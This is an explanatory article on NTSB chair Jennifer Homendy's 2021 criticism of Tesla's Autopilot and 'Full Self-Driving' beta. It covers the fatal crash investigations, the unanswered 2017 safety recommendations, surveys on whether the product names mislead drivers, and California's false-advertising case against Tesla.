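# NTSB Chair Jennifer Homendy's 2021 Criticism of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta

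## The Autopilot crashes and the recommendations Tesla left unanswered

In the autumn of 2021, Jennifer Homendy, the new chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), criticized Tesla for calling its driver-assistance software "Full Self-Driving", a name she considered misleading. Krisher (2021) reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* that she wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on 25 October and asked the company to act on safety recommendations it had left unanswered for four years. By then, Tesla was letting more owners request a test version of the software without first correcting what Homendy called "the very design shortcomings" behind several fatal crashes, according to Claims Journal (2021).

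### The agencies and the products

The NTSB investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent more of them, but it cannot make anyone comply. Homendy's predecessor, Robert Sumwalt, told the US Senate in written testimony that "the NTSB is not a regulatory agency" (Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

That power lies with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can compel a recall. It does not approve cars before they go on sale. Carmakers certify their own products against the standards, as NHTSA (2020) explained in a letter to the NTSB, and where no standard exists, the manufacturer decides when a new system is ready. No standard covered partial automation, so NHTSA's main way to regulate it was by acting against defects that posed an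 unreasonable risk to safety.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Manufacturers design each Level 2 system for certain roads, speeds, weather and light, and engineers call these operating limits its operational design domain. The system also depends on driver monitoring, such as a sensor in the steering column or a camera in the cabin, to check that the driver is attentive.

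Tesla had three Level 2 products with easily confused names in 2021. Autopilot, designed mainly for highways, combined cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) package was a paid option that added features such as automatic lane changes. The FSD beta was test software that extended automated steering to city streets, and Tesla began giving it to selected customers in October 2020. The Tesla crashes behind Homendy's letter all involved Autopilot and happened before Tesla released the beta.

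### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car struck the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver, Joshua Brown. The fullest account is the NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

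Neither Brown nor the car braked. Automatic emergency braking of that period worked for rear-end collisions, not for crossing traffic, and the car's data contain no sign that it detected the trailer. The investigators calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, so a driver watching the road would probably have had time to react. Brown's last input was to raise the cruising speed, almost two minutes before the impact.

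US-27A has four lanes and a median, but it also has junctions and private driveways, so other vehicles can cross it. Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The software did not enforce this. Drivers could turn on Autopilot wherever it detected adequate lane markings, and Brown had used it earlier in the trip on an undivided two-lane road.

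Autopilot already used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road and set a maximum speed, which was 5 mph over the limit on the two-lane road and 90 mph on US-27A. Tesla could have used the same data to keep the system off on those roads.

The trip lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. In that time the system detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time, and at one point it went nearly six minutes without detecting them. It displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded the first warning chime six times. It never reached the second, louder chime because a touch on the wheel restarted the sequence.

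Even a much higher figure would not have shown that Brown was paying attention. Autopilot sensed torque, the turning force on the wheel, which the weight of a resting hand can produce. Driving is a visual task, but a driver could pass this test with a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or fail it while watching the road with both hands in their lap. The NTSB concluded that torque was "a poor surrogate means" of judging a driver's engagement, and noted that the 2018 Cadillac CT6 used a small infrared camera to follow the driver's head.

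The board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor, because the design had let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways contrary to Tesla's guidance. NHTSA had closed its investigation of the same crash in January 2017 without identifying a defect, because it found that the systems had performed as designed. Both findings can be true, since the NTSB objected to the design itself.

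Board member Christopher Hart also objected to the name "Autopilot." In a concurring statement, he wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial job when the autopilot is flying, but "Joe and Suzy Public" might conclude from the word that they don't need to pay attention.

### H-17-41 and H-17-42

The NTSB made a recommendation for each of its two criticisms of the design. In H-17-41, it asked manufacturers to add safeguards limiting automated control systems to "those conditions for which they were designed". For Autopilot, that could mean preventing drivers from turning it on where a road has cross traffic. In H-17-42, the NTSB asked manufacturers to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and to alert the driver when it is lacking.

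The NTSB sent both recommendations to six makers of Level 2 cars: Tesla and the American arms of Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo Cars. Tesla's copy went out on 28 September 2017, according to Homendy's letter, quoted in Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* In a companion recommendation, H-17-38, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had installed the safeguards on operating limits.

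After the crash, Tesla released a software update in September 2016 that shortened the wait for a first warning to two or three minutes at speeds above 45 mph and locked drivers out of Autosteer for up to an hour after three warnings. The NTSB knew of these changes when it wrote the recommendations but thought them insufficient, because the sensor was the same and Autopilot still worked on any well-marked road. A United Nations regulation then about to take effect in Europe was stricter, requiring a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and deactivation after a minute.

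### Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach

In the next case, on 22 January 2018, a Model S with Autopilot on was following another vehicle in a carpool lane in Culver City, California, when that vehicle moved aside to avoid a parked fire truck. With the lane apparently clear, Autopilot accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph, and the car hit the fire truck at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The driver, who had been having coffee and a bagel, never saw the truck. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip and had detected hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* includes Autopilot's design in the probable cause, whereas it had been a contributing factor in the Williston crash.

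Tesla answered that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance", and that the system reminds drivers of their responsibility and locks them out if they ignore its warnings (Fortune, 2019). The safety claim rested on Tesla's own quarterly data and is hard to assess because Autopilot was mainly for highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The NTSB had already concluded after the Williston crash that nobody could determine the safety effect of such systems without reliable figures on the miles driven with them, and had asked NHTSA to require those figures.

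Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died on 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California. Autopilot steered his Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang had complained that the car had veered towards the same spot before. The summary of NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot's steering, "due to system limitations", and Huang's failure to respond. The board attributed that failure to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It named Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing factor. Beene and Levin (2020) report in *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB* that Autopilot failed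 to detect Huang's hands on the wheel for about a third of the drive.

The Mountain View crash is much more relevant to H-17-42 than to H-17-41. The highway had ramps and no cross traffic, so a restriction by road type would have allowed Autopilot there.

The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, involved both weaknesses and was very similar to the one in Williston. On 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway and across US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Model 3 on Autopilot, travelling at 69 mph, hit the trailer without braking and lost its roof, killing its 50-year-old driver. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) noted that the five-mile stretch of road had about 34 intersections and private driveways. The summary of NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again begins with the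 truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time, the board also listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was built for as a contributing factor. It also faulted NHTSA for never developing the verification method the board had requested in 2017.

The Delray Beach data also show that a faster torque warning would have achieved little. According to the copy of the investigation brief in AI Incident Database's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the car detected no force on the wheel for 7.7 seconds before the impact, and Autopilot issued no warning. At 69 mph a car covers nearly 800 feet in that time, yet 7.7 seconds is only about half the interval that the European rule allowed. A camera might have detected a driver looking away, and blocking Autopilot on roads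 with cross traffic would have prevented its use there.

### Tesla and the NTSB before Homendy became chair

Relations between Tesla and the NTSB had broken down by then. The NTSB lets a manufacturer join an investigation as a "party" and supply technical staff, on condition that it does not release investigative information on its own. Tesla signed such an agreement for Mountain View. Sumwalt described what followed in a letter to Musk dated 12 April 2018 (NTSB, 2018). He had telephoned Musk on 6 April about an earlier release of crash data, and Musk had said that Tesla wished to remain a party. Within days Tesla issued a press statement that speculated about the cause of the crash, and on 11 April Sumwalt told Musk that the NTSB had revoked Tesla's party status.

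Tesla said it had withdrawn from the investigation. It called an agreement that kept information from the public for over a year "unacceptable" and accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety, according to the timeline in Fortune (2018). *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) described the withdrawal as an attempt to pre-empt removal, which fits the sequence in Sumwalt's letter.

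By February 2020, almost two and a half years after the NTSB issued the recommendations, Tesla had not formally replied. Most recipients reply within the prescribed 90 days. "It's not the norm," an NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal, though he said Tesla had been in regular contact with the crash investigators. The other five carmakers had told the NTSB what their systems did to keep drivers engaged and prevent misuse. The agency accepted their replies but kept the recommendations open for all of them.

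Tesla did give those investigators a reason for rejecting H-17-41. During the Mountain View inquiry, it argued that operating limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where the system is suitable. Sumwalt reported this to the Senate in November 2019 and noted that Tesla's own instructions described Autopilot as unsuitable for city streets, sharp curves and places with cross traffic. Tesla's argument follows from the definition of Level 2, in which the driver is responsible for everything, but it relies on drivers to know and respect the limits, which the drivers at Williston and Delray Beach had not done.

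When the board met to consider the Mountain View crash in February 2020, Sumwalt said it was time to stop enabling drivers "to pretend that they have driverless cars". Homendy, who was not yet chair, criticized NHTSA for saying recently that it was trying to hold back regulation so that cars would cost less. "What we should not do is lower the bar on safety," Beene and Levin quoted her as saying. In a new recommendation, H-20-2, the board asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, its foreseeable misuse and its availability outside its operating limits posed an unreasonable risk and, if NHTSA found any defect, to force Tesla to correct it.

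NHTSA declined in June 2020, saying it had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted", and asked the NTSB to close the recommendation. It also rejected H-17-38. It argued that operating conditions vary in many ways, from weather to traffic, and that Level 2 systems differ so much that a single objective test would be extremely hard to write, "if not impossible". Its position on the central point was close to Tesla's, that a driver-assistance system relies on an attentive driver to manage those conditions. Testing for every condition is difficult, but the relevant condition in the two Florida crashes was road type, which Autopilot could already identify.

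Sumwalt raised the subject again on 1 February 2021, in comments on NHTSA's plans for regulating more highly automated vehicles. Tesla had by then released the FSD beta, and Sumwalt argued that it was therefore testing highly automated technology on public roads "with limited oversight or reporting requirements" (NTSB, 2021). Tesla's disclaimer said that drivers must supervise the software, but Sumwalt wrote that NHTSA's "hands-off approach" still posed a potential risk to motorists and other road users. An attachment on the status of the 2017 recommendations listed H-17-41 and H-17-42 as "Open—Acceptable Response" for five of the carmakers and "Open—Unacceptable Response" for Tesla.

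## Homendy's interviews, her letter to Musk and Tesla's response

Homendy, a former congressional staffer who had sat on the board since 2018, succeeded Sumwalt as chair on 13 August 2021. Later that month she gave Bloomberg her first interview as chair, and she was much milder about Tesla than she would be a month later. According to the extracts in Jalopnik's *The NTSB Chief Has Some Real Talk For Tesla*, she praised the company's cooperation with earlier investigations and did not want to single it out. She said carmakers had a duty, "whether it's Tesla or anyone else", "to be honest in what their technology does and does not do".

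Homendy said that television advertisements for various vehicles gave the false impression that the cars could steer and brake on their own. She had also just been to a conference of state highway safety officials, most of whom said they thought some models could operate themselves. "I was stunned," she told Bloomberg. Her account is anecdotal, but it concerns people who work in road safety. Jalopnik took her remarks as a criticism of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", while admitting that she "didn't say that specifically".

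Homendy added that she heard a lot about innovation and investment but not much about safety. In another early interview, which The Express Tribune carried, she told Reuters that the focus had been "on innovation over safety" and that she hoped that was changing.

### "Misleading and irresponsible"

Musk announced in September that customers would be able to request the FSD beta, which only selected testers had been using until then. He had called an August version "actually not great", as Tangermann noted in *Gov Official Tears Apart Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Feature*.

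Homendy responded in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, published around 20 September. This time she singled Tesla out, calling the name "Full Self-Driving" "misleading and irresponsible" and saying that Tesla "has clearly misled numerous people to misuse and abuse technology". Tesla's warnings did not change her mind, because she thought consumers paid more attention to marketing than to owners' manuals or carmakers' websites, Green Car Reports wrote. She also said that "basic safety issues have to be addressed" before Tesla took the software to more city streets, as Hansen reported in *Tesla Full Self Driving labelled 'misleading and irresponsible'* (2021).

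Homendy had much better support for the second complaint than for the first. The NTSB had investigated four Tesla crashes and criticized Autopilot's design in all of them, but it had never found that a product's name contributed to a crash. Christopher Hart's 2017 remarks about the word "Autopilot" were his own and concerned a different name. Homendy's statement that Tesla had "clearly misled" people went further than the board's findings.

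Musk's only known reaction was a post on 25 September that linked to Homendy's Wikipedia page. Hostile edits followed, and Wikipedia fully protected the page so that only administrators could change it. In *Tesla (TSLA) Trolls Attack the Wikipedia Page of the NTSB Director*, Saleem accused Musk of turning his supporters' anger on her. The post doesn't prove that he meant to, but it left both of her complaints unanswered.

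### The letter of 25 October

A month later, Homendy repeated her complaint about safeguards in a letter to Musk. It was dated 25 October, the day after Tesla withdrew the newest version of the beta because of faults. In the passages quoted by the press, she does not object to the name "Full Self-Driving".

In her letter, Homendy reminded Musk of the two recommendations that the NTSB had sent to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017. The other five had replied and described what they would do. Tesla was "the only manufacturer that did not officially respond", she wrote, as quoted in IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades* (2021).

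Homendy thanked Tesla for helping with two investigations then under way, into fatal crashes in Spring, Texas, and Coral Gables, Florida, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. But the NTSB handles recommendations separately from investigations, and the officials who track recommendations had received nothing from Tesla. NTSB spokesman Chris O'Neil had said in February 2020 that contact with investigators "doesn't replace the need for formal responses". The agency uses those responses to learn what a company is doing about a recommendation and how far it has got, and to decide whether to recommend something else, he said in Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB*.

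Homendy then discussed the crashes. Since 2017, the NTSB had investigated two more deaths, at Mountain View and Delray Beach, and the Delray Beach crash was nearly the same as the one at Williston. She wrote that the investigations had shown that "the potential for misuse requires a system design change to ensure safety". She was asking Tesla to change the car itself, and would not have been satisfied with better instructions for drivers.

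In her letter to Musk, Homendy also quoted Tesla's statement that "safety is always the primary design requirement for a Tesla" (Hawkins, 2021, *Tesla keeps ignoring the government's requests to fix Autopilot*). In her view, Tesla had undercut that statement by offering the FSD beta to more owners before addressing Autopilot's shortcomings.

Crashes on Autopilot are reasonable but indirect evidence about the beta. The beta depended just as much on an attentive driver, and it operated among cross traffic and pedestrians. If Tesla's cars could not reliably tell whether a driver was attentive on a highway, that weakness would matter more in a town, where drivers usually have less time to react.

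Homendy wrote that the NTSB had long argued for technology that prevents crashes, but that companies had to introduce it "with the safety of all road users foremost in mind". She closed by asking Musk, if he was serious about putting safety "front and center", to complete action on the recommendations from four years earlier.

### Does a Level 2 system need built-in limits?

The letter also addressed Tesla's one argument against the recommendations. According to Jalopnik, Homendy rejected the claim that Tesla need not restrict Autopilot because a Level 2 driver must always be ready to take over. Tesla had made this argument in the Mountain View investigation, and NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) quotes the company as saying that "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

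Leaving this decision to drivers has some merit. Drivers have always decided where to use ordinary cruise control, and they can see roadworks, ice or a crowd leaving a stadium, none of which a map is likely to show. A fixed restriction would also stop careful drivers from using the system on roads where it might help them. CleanTechnica's *Washington Post Asks Why Tesla Autopilot Can Be Used In Places* (2023) relays comments by Steven Cliff, a former head of NHTSA, who summed up Tesla's philosophy as letting the operator decide what is safe, with "a lot of flexibility to make that determination".

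The NTSB first answered that Tesla had misread SAE's J3016, the standard that defines the levels of automation. J3016 does treat the operational design domain of a Level 2 system as limited, but that doesn't settle whether the software or the driver should enforce the limits.

The second, practical answer was that the car could already identify the type of road it was on. Cliff agreed, saying "The Tesla knows where it is," and asked why drivers could use the system in places it wasn't designed for. A restriction by road type would not deal with ice or roadworks, but it would have applied in both Florida crashes.

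The NTSB's best argument was that "humans generally perform poorly in the role of monitor" and can become complacent when a system works reliably for long periods. Tesla's position depends on drivers watching the road because they are responsible for doing so, but automation itself causes some of the inattention that Tesla expected them to avoid. The drivers in all four Tesla crashes were legally responsible, and the NTSB found that none of them was supervising the car properly.

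NHTSA had accepted much of this reasoning in its 2016 enforcement guidance, which said that carmakers should allow for foreseeable misuse. According to the guidance, a semi-autonomous system might pose an unreasonable risk if it let the driver give up control but did not adequately provide for moments when a distracted driver had to take over again. The guidance did not require limits by road type, but under it a manufacturer's duty did not end once it had told the driver to pay attention.

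### "A design flaw"

Homendy applied the same reasoning to the name on CNBC's *Squawk Box* on 26 October, the day after the letter. When the host pointed out that Musk had told users of the beta to be extremely vigilant, Homendy replied, "That's not enough." She said that if a company markets something as full self-driving when it isn't, and people misuse it, "you have a design flaw, and you have to prevent that misuse". Part of preventing it, she said, "is how you talk about your technology". Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla sympathetically, published the longest extract in *Tesla gets scathing criticism from NTSB Chair over FSD branding, driver monitoring*.

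Homendy's two complaints had been largely separate until she spoke on CNBC, where she treated the name as part of the design, since both affect how people use the car. In her view, a maker that can predict that owners will overestimate a product should change the product, the description or both.

"Misuse" can refer to either deliberate behavior or a mistake. NHTSA defines it as a deliberate choice by an operator who knows and understands the system's limitations. Playing a game on a phone despite knowing better fits that definition, but looking away because the name suggests the car can drive itself is a mistake. A more accurate name could help prevent the mistake but would do little about deliberate misuse. Better driver monitoring and limits by road type, which the NTSB had formally requested, could protect drivers in both cases.

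### Tesla's response

Tesla did not comment publicly on the letter when it appeared. Reporters left messages, but the company had disbanded its media relations department, as Krisher noted. Tesla still maintained that Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" were driver-assistance systems and that drivers had to pay attention and be ready to intervene.

Tesla did not stop the release either. In the week of the letter, it was still giving the beta to more owners who asked for it, but only if they had a high Safety Score, a rating Tesla calculated from how they drove.

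The score probably kept the software away from some reckless drivers, but it satisfied neither recommendation. It measured how carefully someone drove before receiving the beta, so it could not establish whether that person would keep watching the road after weeks of seeing the car steer itself correctly. It also did not limit where the car could steer itself.

Tesla's supporters argued that the company had already addressed the NTSB's concerns, whether or not it had replied to the agency. CleanTechnica's *NTSB Chair Seems Overly Concerned About Tesla Terminology While Ignoring Warnings* (2021) made this argument in its headline, which also mentioned Tesla's "nags", the alerts that tell a driver to hold the wheel. Teslarati said that Tesla had made its visual and audible alerts more frequent through software updates and had more recently begun using the cabin camera to check whether the driver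 was watching the road.

H-17-42 was the recommendation on sensing a driver's engagement, and the camera addressed it much better than the more frequent alerts did. The camera could observe the driver's face, like the one in the Cadillac that the NTSB had cited. The alerts left the sensor unchanged, an objection the NTSB had raised after Tesla's 2016 update.

How well a cabin camera answers H-17-42 depends on how the software uses its images. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es, which also monitor the driver with a camera. Ford's system restarted its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road. It also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object held in the same line of sight, such as a phone. These findings show that a car can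 have a cabin camera and still fail to do what H-17-42 asked, though they are not direct evidence about Tesla's software in 2021.

The supporters had no answer for H-17-41, since neither a camera pointed at the driver nor an alert stops anyone from turning on Autopilot on a road with cross traffic. Teslarati said the 2017 recommendations were about driver monitoring, which leaves out half of them.

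If Tesla believed that the camera met H-17-42, it had good reason to tell the NTSB. Had it sent a letter like those from the other five carmakers, it might well have received a better rating on that recommendation, even if it and the NTSB still disagreed about the other one.

### Whether Homendy prejudged the product

An opinion piece in Teslarati, written after the Wall Street Journal interview, objected to an investigator making such comments at all. It argued that NTSB officials should stay impartial and that Tesla might not get "a fair chance" to prove its software. The writer said that Tesla told every buyer the car was not yet autonomous and that drivers who ignored the warnings lost the use of the system for the rest of the trip, and he asked whether anyone blames BMW when a drunk driver crashes one of its cars.

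The comparison with BMW is weak because the NTSB had found that partial automation can make a driver less attentive, whereas an ordinary car doesn't make its driver drunk. The argument about impartiality is more serious. The NTSB had two Tesla investigations open at the time, and people trust its findings partly because it waits for the evidence. A chair who says on television that a company has misled its customers makes those findings harder to trust, even though the NTSB has no power to approve or ban the software.

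The objection fails against the letter, however, because Homendy was asking Tesla to act on conclusions that the board had reached after long investigations, and pressing for that is part of a chair's job. The objection is stronger against her remarks about the name. The board had not investigated whether "Full Self-Driving" misled anyone, and she could have said that the name worried her without claiming that it had "clearly misled numerous people".

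### No formal reply

According to CleanTechnica, the Washington Post reported in December 2023, more than two years after the letter, that Homendy said Musk had never responded. Tesla answered the newspaper in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), posted on 9 January, which called the article "particularly egregious in its misstatements". The company said that its data showed its systems were saving lives, and that it would be "morally indefensible" not to make them more widely available.

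That statement was addressed to the public and did not respond to H-17-41 or H-17-42. There is no known public record of a formal reply from Tesla since. The NTSB updated the status of several older recommendations on automated driving in its March 2026 Ford report. According to the abstract, those were addressed to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA and SAE International.

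## The name: evidence that it misleads and California's case against Tesla

Homendy's complaint about the name combined the claims that "Full Self-Driving" was inaccurate, that people misunderstood it, and that the misunderstanding caused crashes. There is strong evidence for the first claim, reasonable evidence for the second, and very little for the third.

In 2021, neither the FSD package nor the FSD beta could drive a car safely without a person watching the road, as Tesla itself said. Tesla defended the product's longer name, "Full Self-Driving Capability", as a description of the future. Its lawyers argued at a hearing in June 2024 that the cars would be able to drive themselves after later software updates (Claims Journal, 2024). A buyer could not tell from the name alone that self-driving depended on future updates, and Tesla had been selling the package since 2016.

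The accuracy of "Autopilot" is more debatable. Tesla has long maintained that the word refers to aircraft systems, which still need a pilot. The comparison is fair, but as Christopher Hart had pointed out, it only helps people who know that those systems need a pilot.

### What drivers think the names mean

The most direct evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers. In 2018, it surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers by telephone and asked each about two of five Level 2 names, chosen at random, according to the abstract of *What's in a name?* (2020). Each name had about 800 respondents. Interviewers asked which activities would be safe while a system with that name was operating. They did not mention the brands or describe the systems, IIHS explained.

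Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. Young (2019), in *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common*, reported a figure of 33 percent for Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist". For "Traffic Jam Assist", a name used by Audi and Acura, it was 21 percent. The name mattered less for harmless activities. The table in IIHS's *MD CAV Driving automation research program* (2022) shows that 68 percent thought it safe to talk to a passenger with "Autopilot" on, compared with 60 to 65 percent for the other names. But "Autopilot" tied with Cadillac's "Super Cruise" at 37 percent on whether drivers could keep a foot away from the pedals.

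Because IIHS assigned the names at random, differences between the groups of drivers are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 48 to 21 percent. But many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so their answers may reflect the product's reputation as well as the name itself. The survey also did not include "Full Self-Driving", the name Homendy criticized. That more explicit name might well mislead at least as many people.

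After German regulators called "Autopilot" misleading in 2016 and pressed for a new name, Tesla commissioned a survey of owners and announced that 98 percent of those surveyed understood the system's function and limitations (Korosec, 2016, *Tesla to Germany*). The research firm interviewed 675 German owners online over five days, for about three minutes each (Weßner, 2016, *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot*).

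The German result is compatible with the IIHS survey, since owners have used the system and seen its warnings, while most drivers in a national sample have not. The German result is weaker evidence about what owners do, because someone can know that the driver must stay in control and still trust the car enough to look away.

IIHS came closer to measuring that trust in 2022, when it surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. It found that 53 percent of Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The name "Super Cruise" suggests autonomy much less than "Full Self-Driving" does, so a misleading name cannot be the only reason for overconfidence. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, which may influence them as much as anything in its marketing.

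More recently, a polling expert Tesla hired for its 2025 California hearing found that the names had left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Electrek is a trade site very critical of Tesla's marketing, and its summary does not give the poll's questions or sample. Still, the figure is notably high for a poll Tesla commissioned for its own defense.

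### Do the warnings correct the name?

Tesla replied that it tells every driver the truth through its website, manuals and alerts. In a February 2026 court filing, it wrote that nobody could buy or use either product without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous" (reported in Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*).

Homendy said in 2021 that buyers pay more attention to marketing than to manuals. The president of IIHS had drawn a similar conclusion from the 2018 survey. In *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (Lahucik, 2019), he said that Tesla's manual clearly calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but that this message had evidently not reached everyone. The survey is poor support for his conclusion, because most respondents had no reason to have read a Tesla manual. It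 does show what a shopper, or someone borrowing a friend's car, might assume before seeing any warning.

The alerts are harder to dismiss than the manual. Joshua Brown received seven warnings to hold the wheel on his last trip, so he must have known that the system required something of him. Warnings like these probably teach most regular users the rule, but the comfort that Autopilot users reported in 2022 suggests that many did not take it very seriously.

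### The missing link to crashes

When Homendy criticized Tesla in September 2021, some commentators said a new study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) vindicated her. In the study, Alberto Morando and colleagues recorded where Tesla owners were looking shortly before and after they switched off Autopilot on highways. The drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on than when driving manually.

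This supports Homendy's complaint about safeguards, but it is not evidence about the name. Every driver in the study used a system called Autopilot, so the study can't show whether they would have looked away less often if it had a different name. It also measured drivers' glances, not their beliefs about the system.

The crashes don't establish whether the name misleads drivers either. A driver can rely too much on Autopilot because of its name, Musk's public statements, or months of the car working well. Walter Huang had already complained about his car's steering, so it's hard to believe that the word "Autopilot" had persuaded him that the car needed no supervision.

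Electrek argued that a $243 million verdict against Tesla in August 2025, over a fatal Autopilot crash, showed that drivers had been misled. But a verdict about one crash cannot separate the effect of the name from the effects of the design or the company's other statements. To isolate the name's effect, researchers would have to compare crash rates for the same software under two names. Tesla's later renaming does not allow that comparison because the software was changing too.

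### California's accusations

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars and can discipline them for misleading advertising, so it did not need to prove that the name had caused a crash. The DMV began investigating Tesla in May 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), three months before Homendy became chair.

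The DMV brought two cases, one against Tesla's manufacturer license and one against its dealer license. It served the dealer complaint, California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), on 28 July 2022. The department's later press releases date the accusations to November 2023, but the original document and its certificate of service show that they were more than a year old by then.

In the dealer complaint, the DMV objected to four things in Tesla's marketing, which it had seen mainly on the company's website on five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. Two were the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The third was the statement that the system could make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The fourth was a passage telling owners that they would only have to get in and say where they wanted to go, and that the car would park itself after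 dropping them off.

The DMV argued that the names and descriptions presented the cars as autonomous when they were not. On 28 June 2022, Tesla's website had carried a disclaimer that the current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV said that the disclaimer contradicted the original claims, that this contradiction was itself misleading, and that the disclaimer did "not cure the violation". This position is stricter than Homendy's. She had argued only that people overlook the warnings, but by the DMV's reasoning an accurate disclaimer would not excuse a false headline even if everyone read both.

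The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019), two campaign groups, wrote to the California DMV in July 2019 that it and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising nationally, had failed to act on an earlier request about Tesla's marketing. In August 2021, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal also asked the FTC to investigate how Tesla advertised Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving".

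In 2022, after the DMV had filed its accusations, California's legislature passed a law barring carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. The DMV's original case relied on older rules against untrue or misleading advertising. The DMV added the new law to its arguments at the 2025 hearing, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

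### Tesla's defense and the judge's findings

In December 2023, Tesla answered that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 without objecting. It said it had relied on the department's "implicit approval of these brand names" and argued that the state's advertising rules restricted truthful speech protected by the First Amendment. By the time of the hearing, Tesla was also arguing that it had a constitutional right to a jury (Daily Journal, *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising*, 2025).

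The state's delay has no bearing on whether the names are misleading, though it is fair to ask why it waited so long. Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox sided with the DMV in June 2024 and let the case go ahead.

The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025. The DMV asked for both licenses to be suspended for at least 30 days and for restitution to customers. According to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) might lose its right to sell cars in California* (2025), the DMV's witnesses were the officer who had investigated the advertising and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who had worked on the language of driving automation for almost 14 years.

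In a proposed decision dated 20 November 2025, quoted in Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge ruled against Tesla on both names. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge found "Autopilot" misleading but not "unambiguously false", because a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot did not need the driver's constant attention, and placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity.

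Tesla argued that "no reasonable person" would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. That is hard to reconcile with its other argument, that the name described what the cars would one day do, because a customer who paid for that future capability would have to take the name literally. The judge rejected Tesla's claim that its sentence about trips with "no action required" stated future intent, noting that it was in the present tense.

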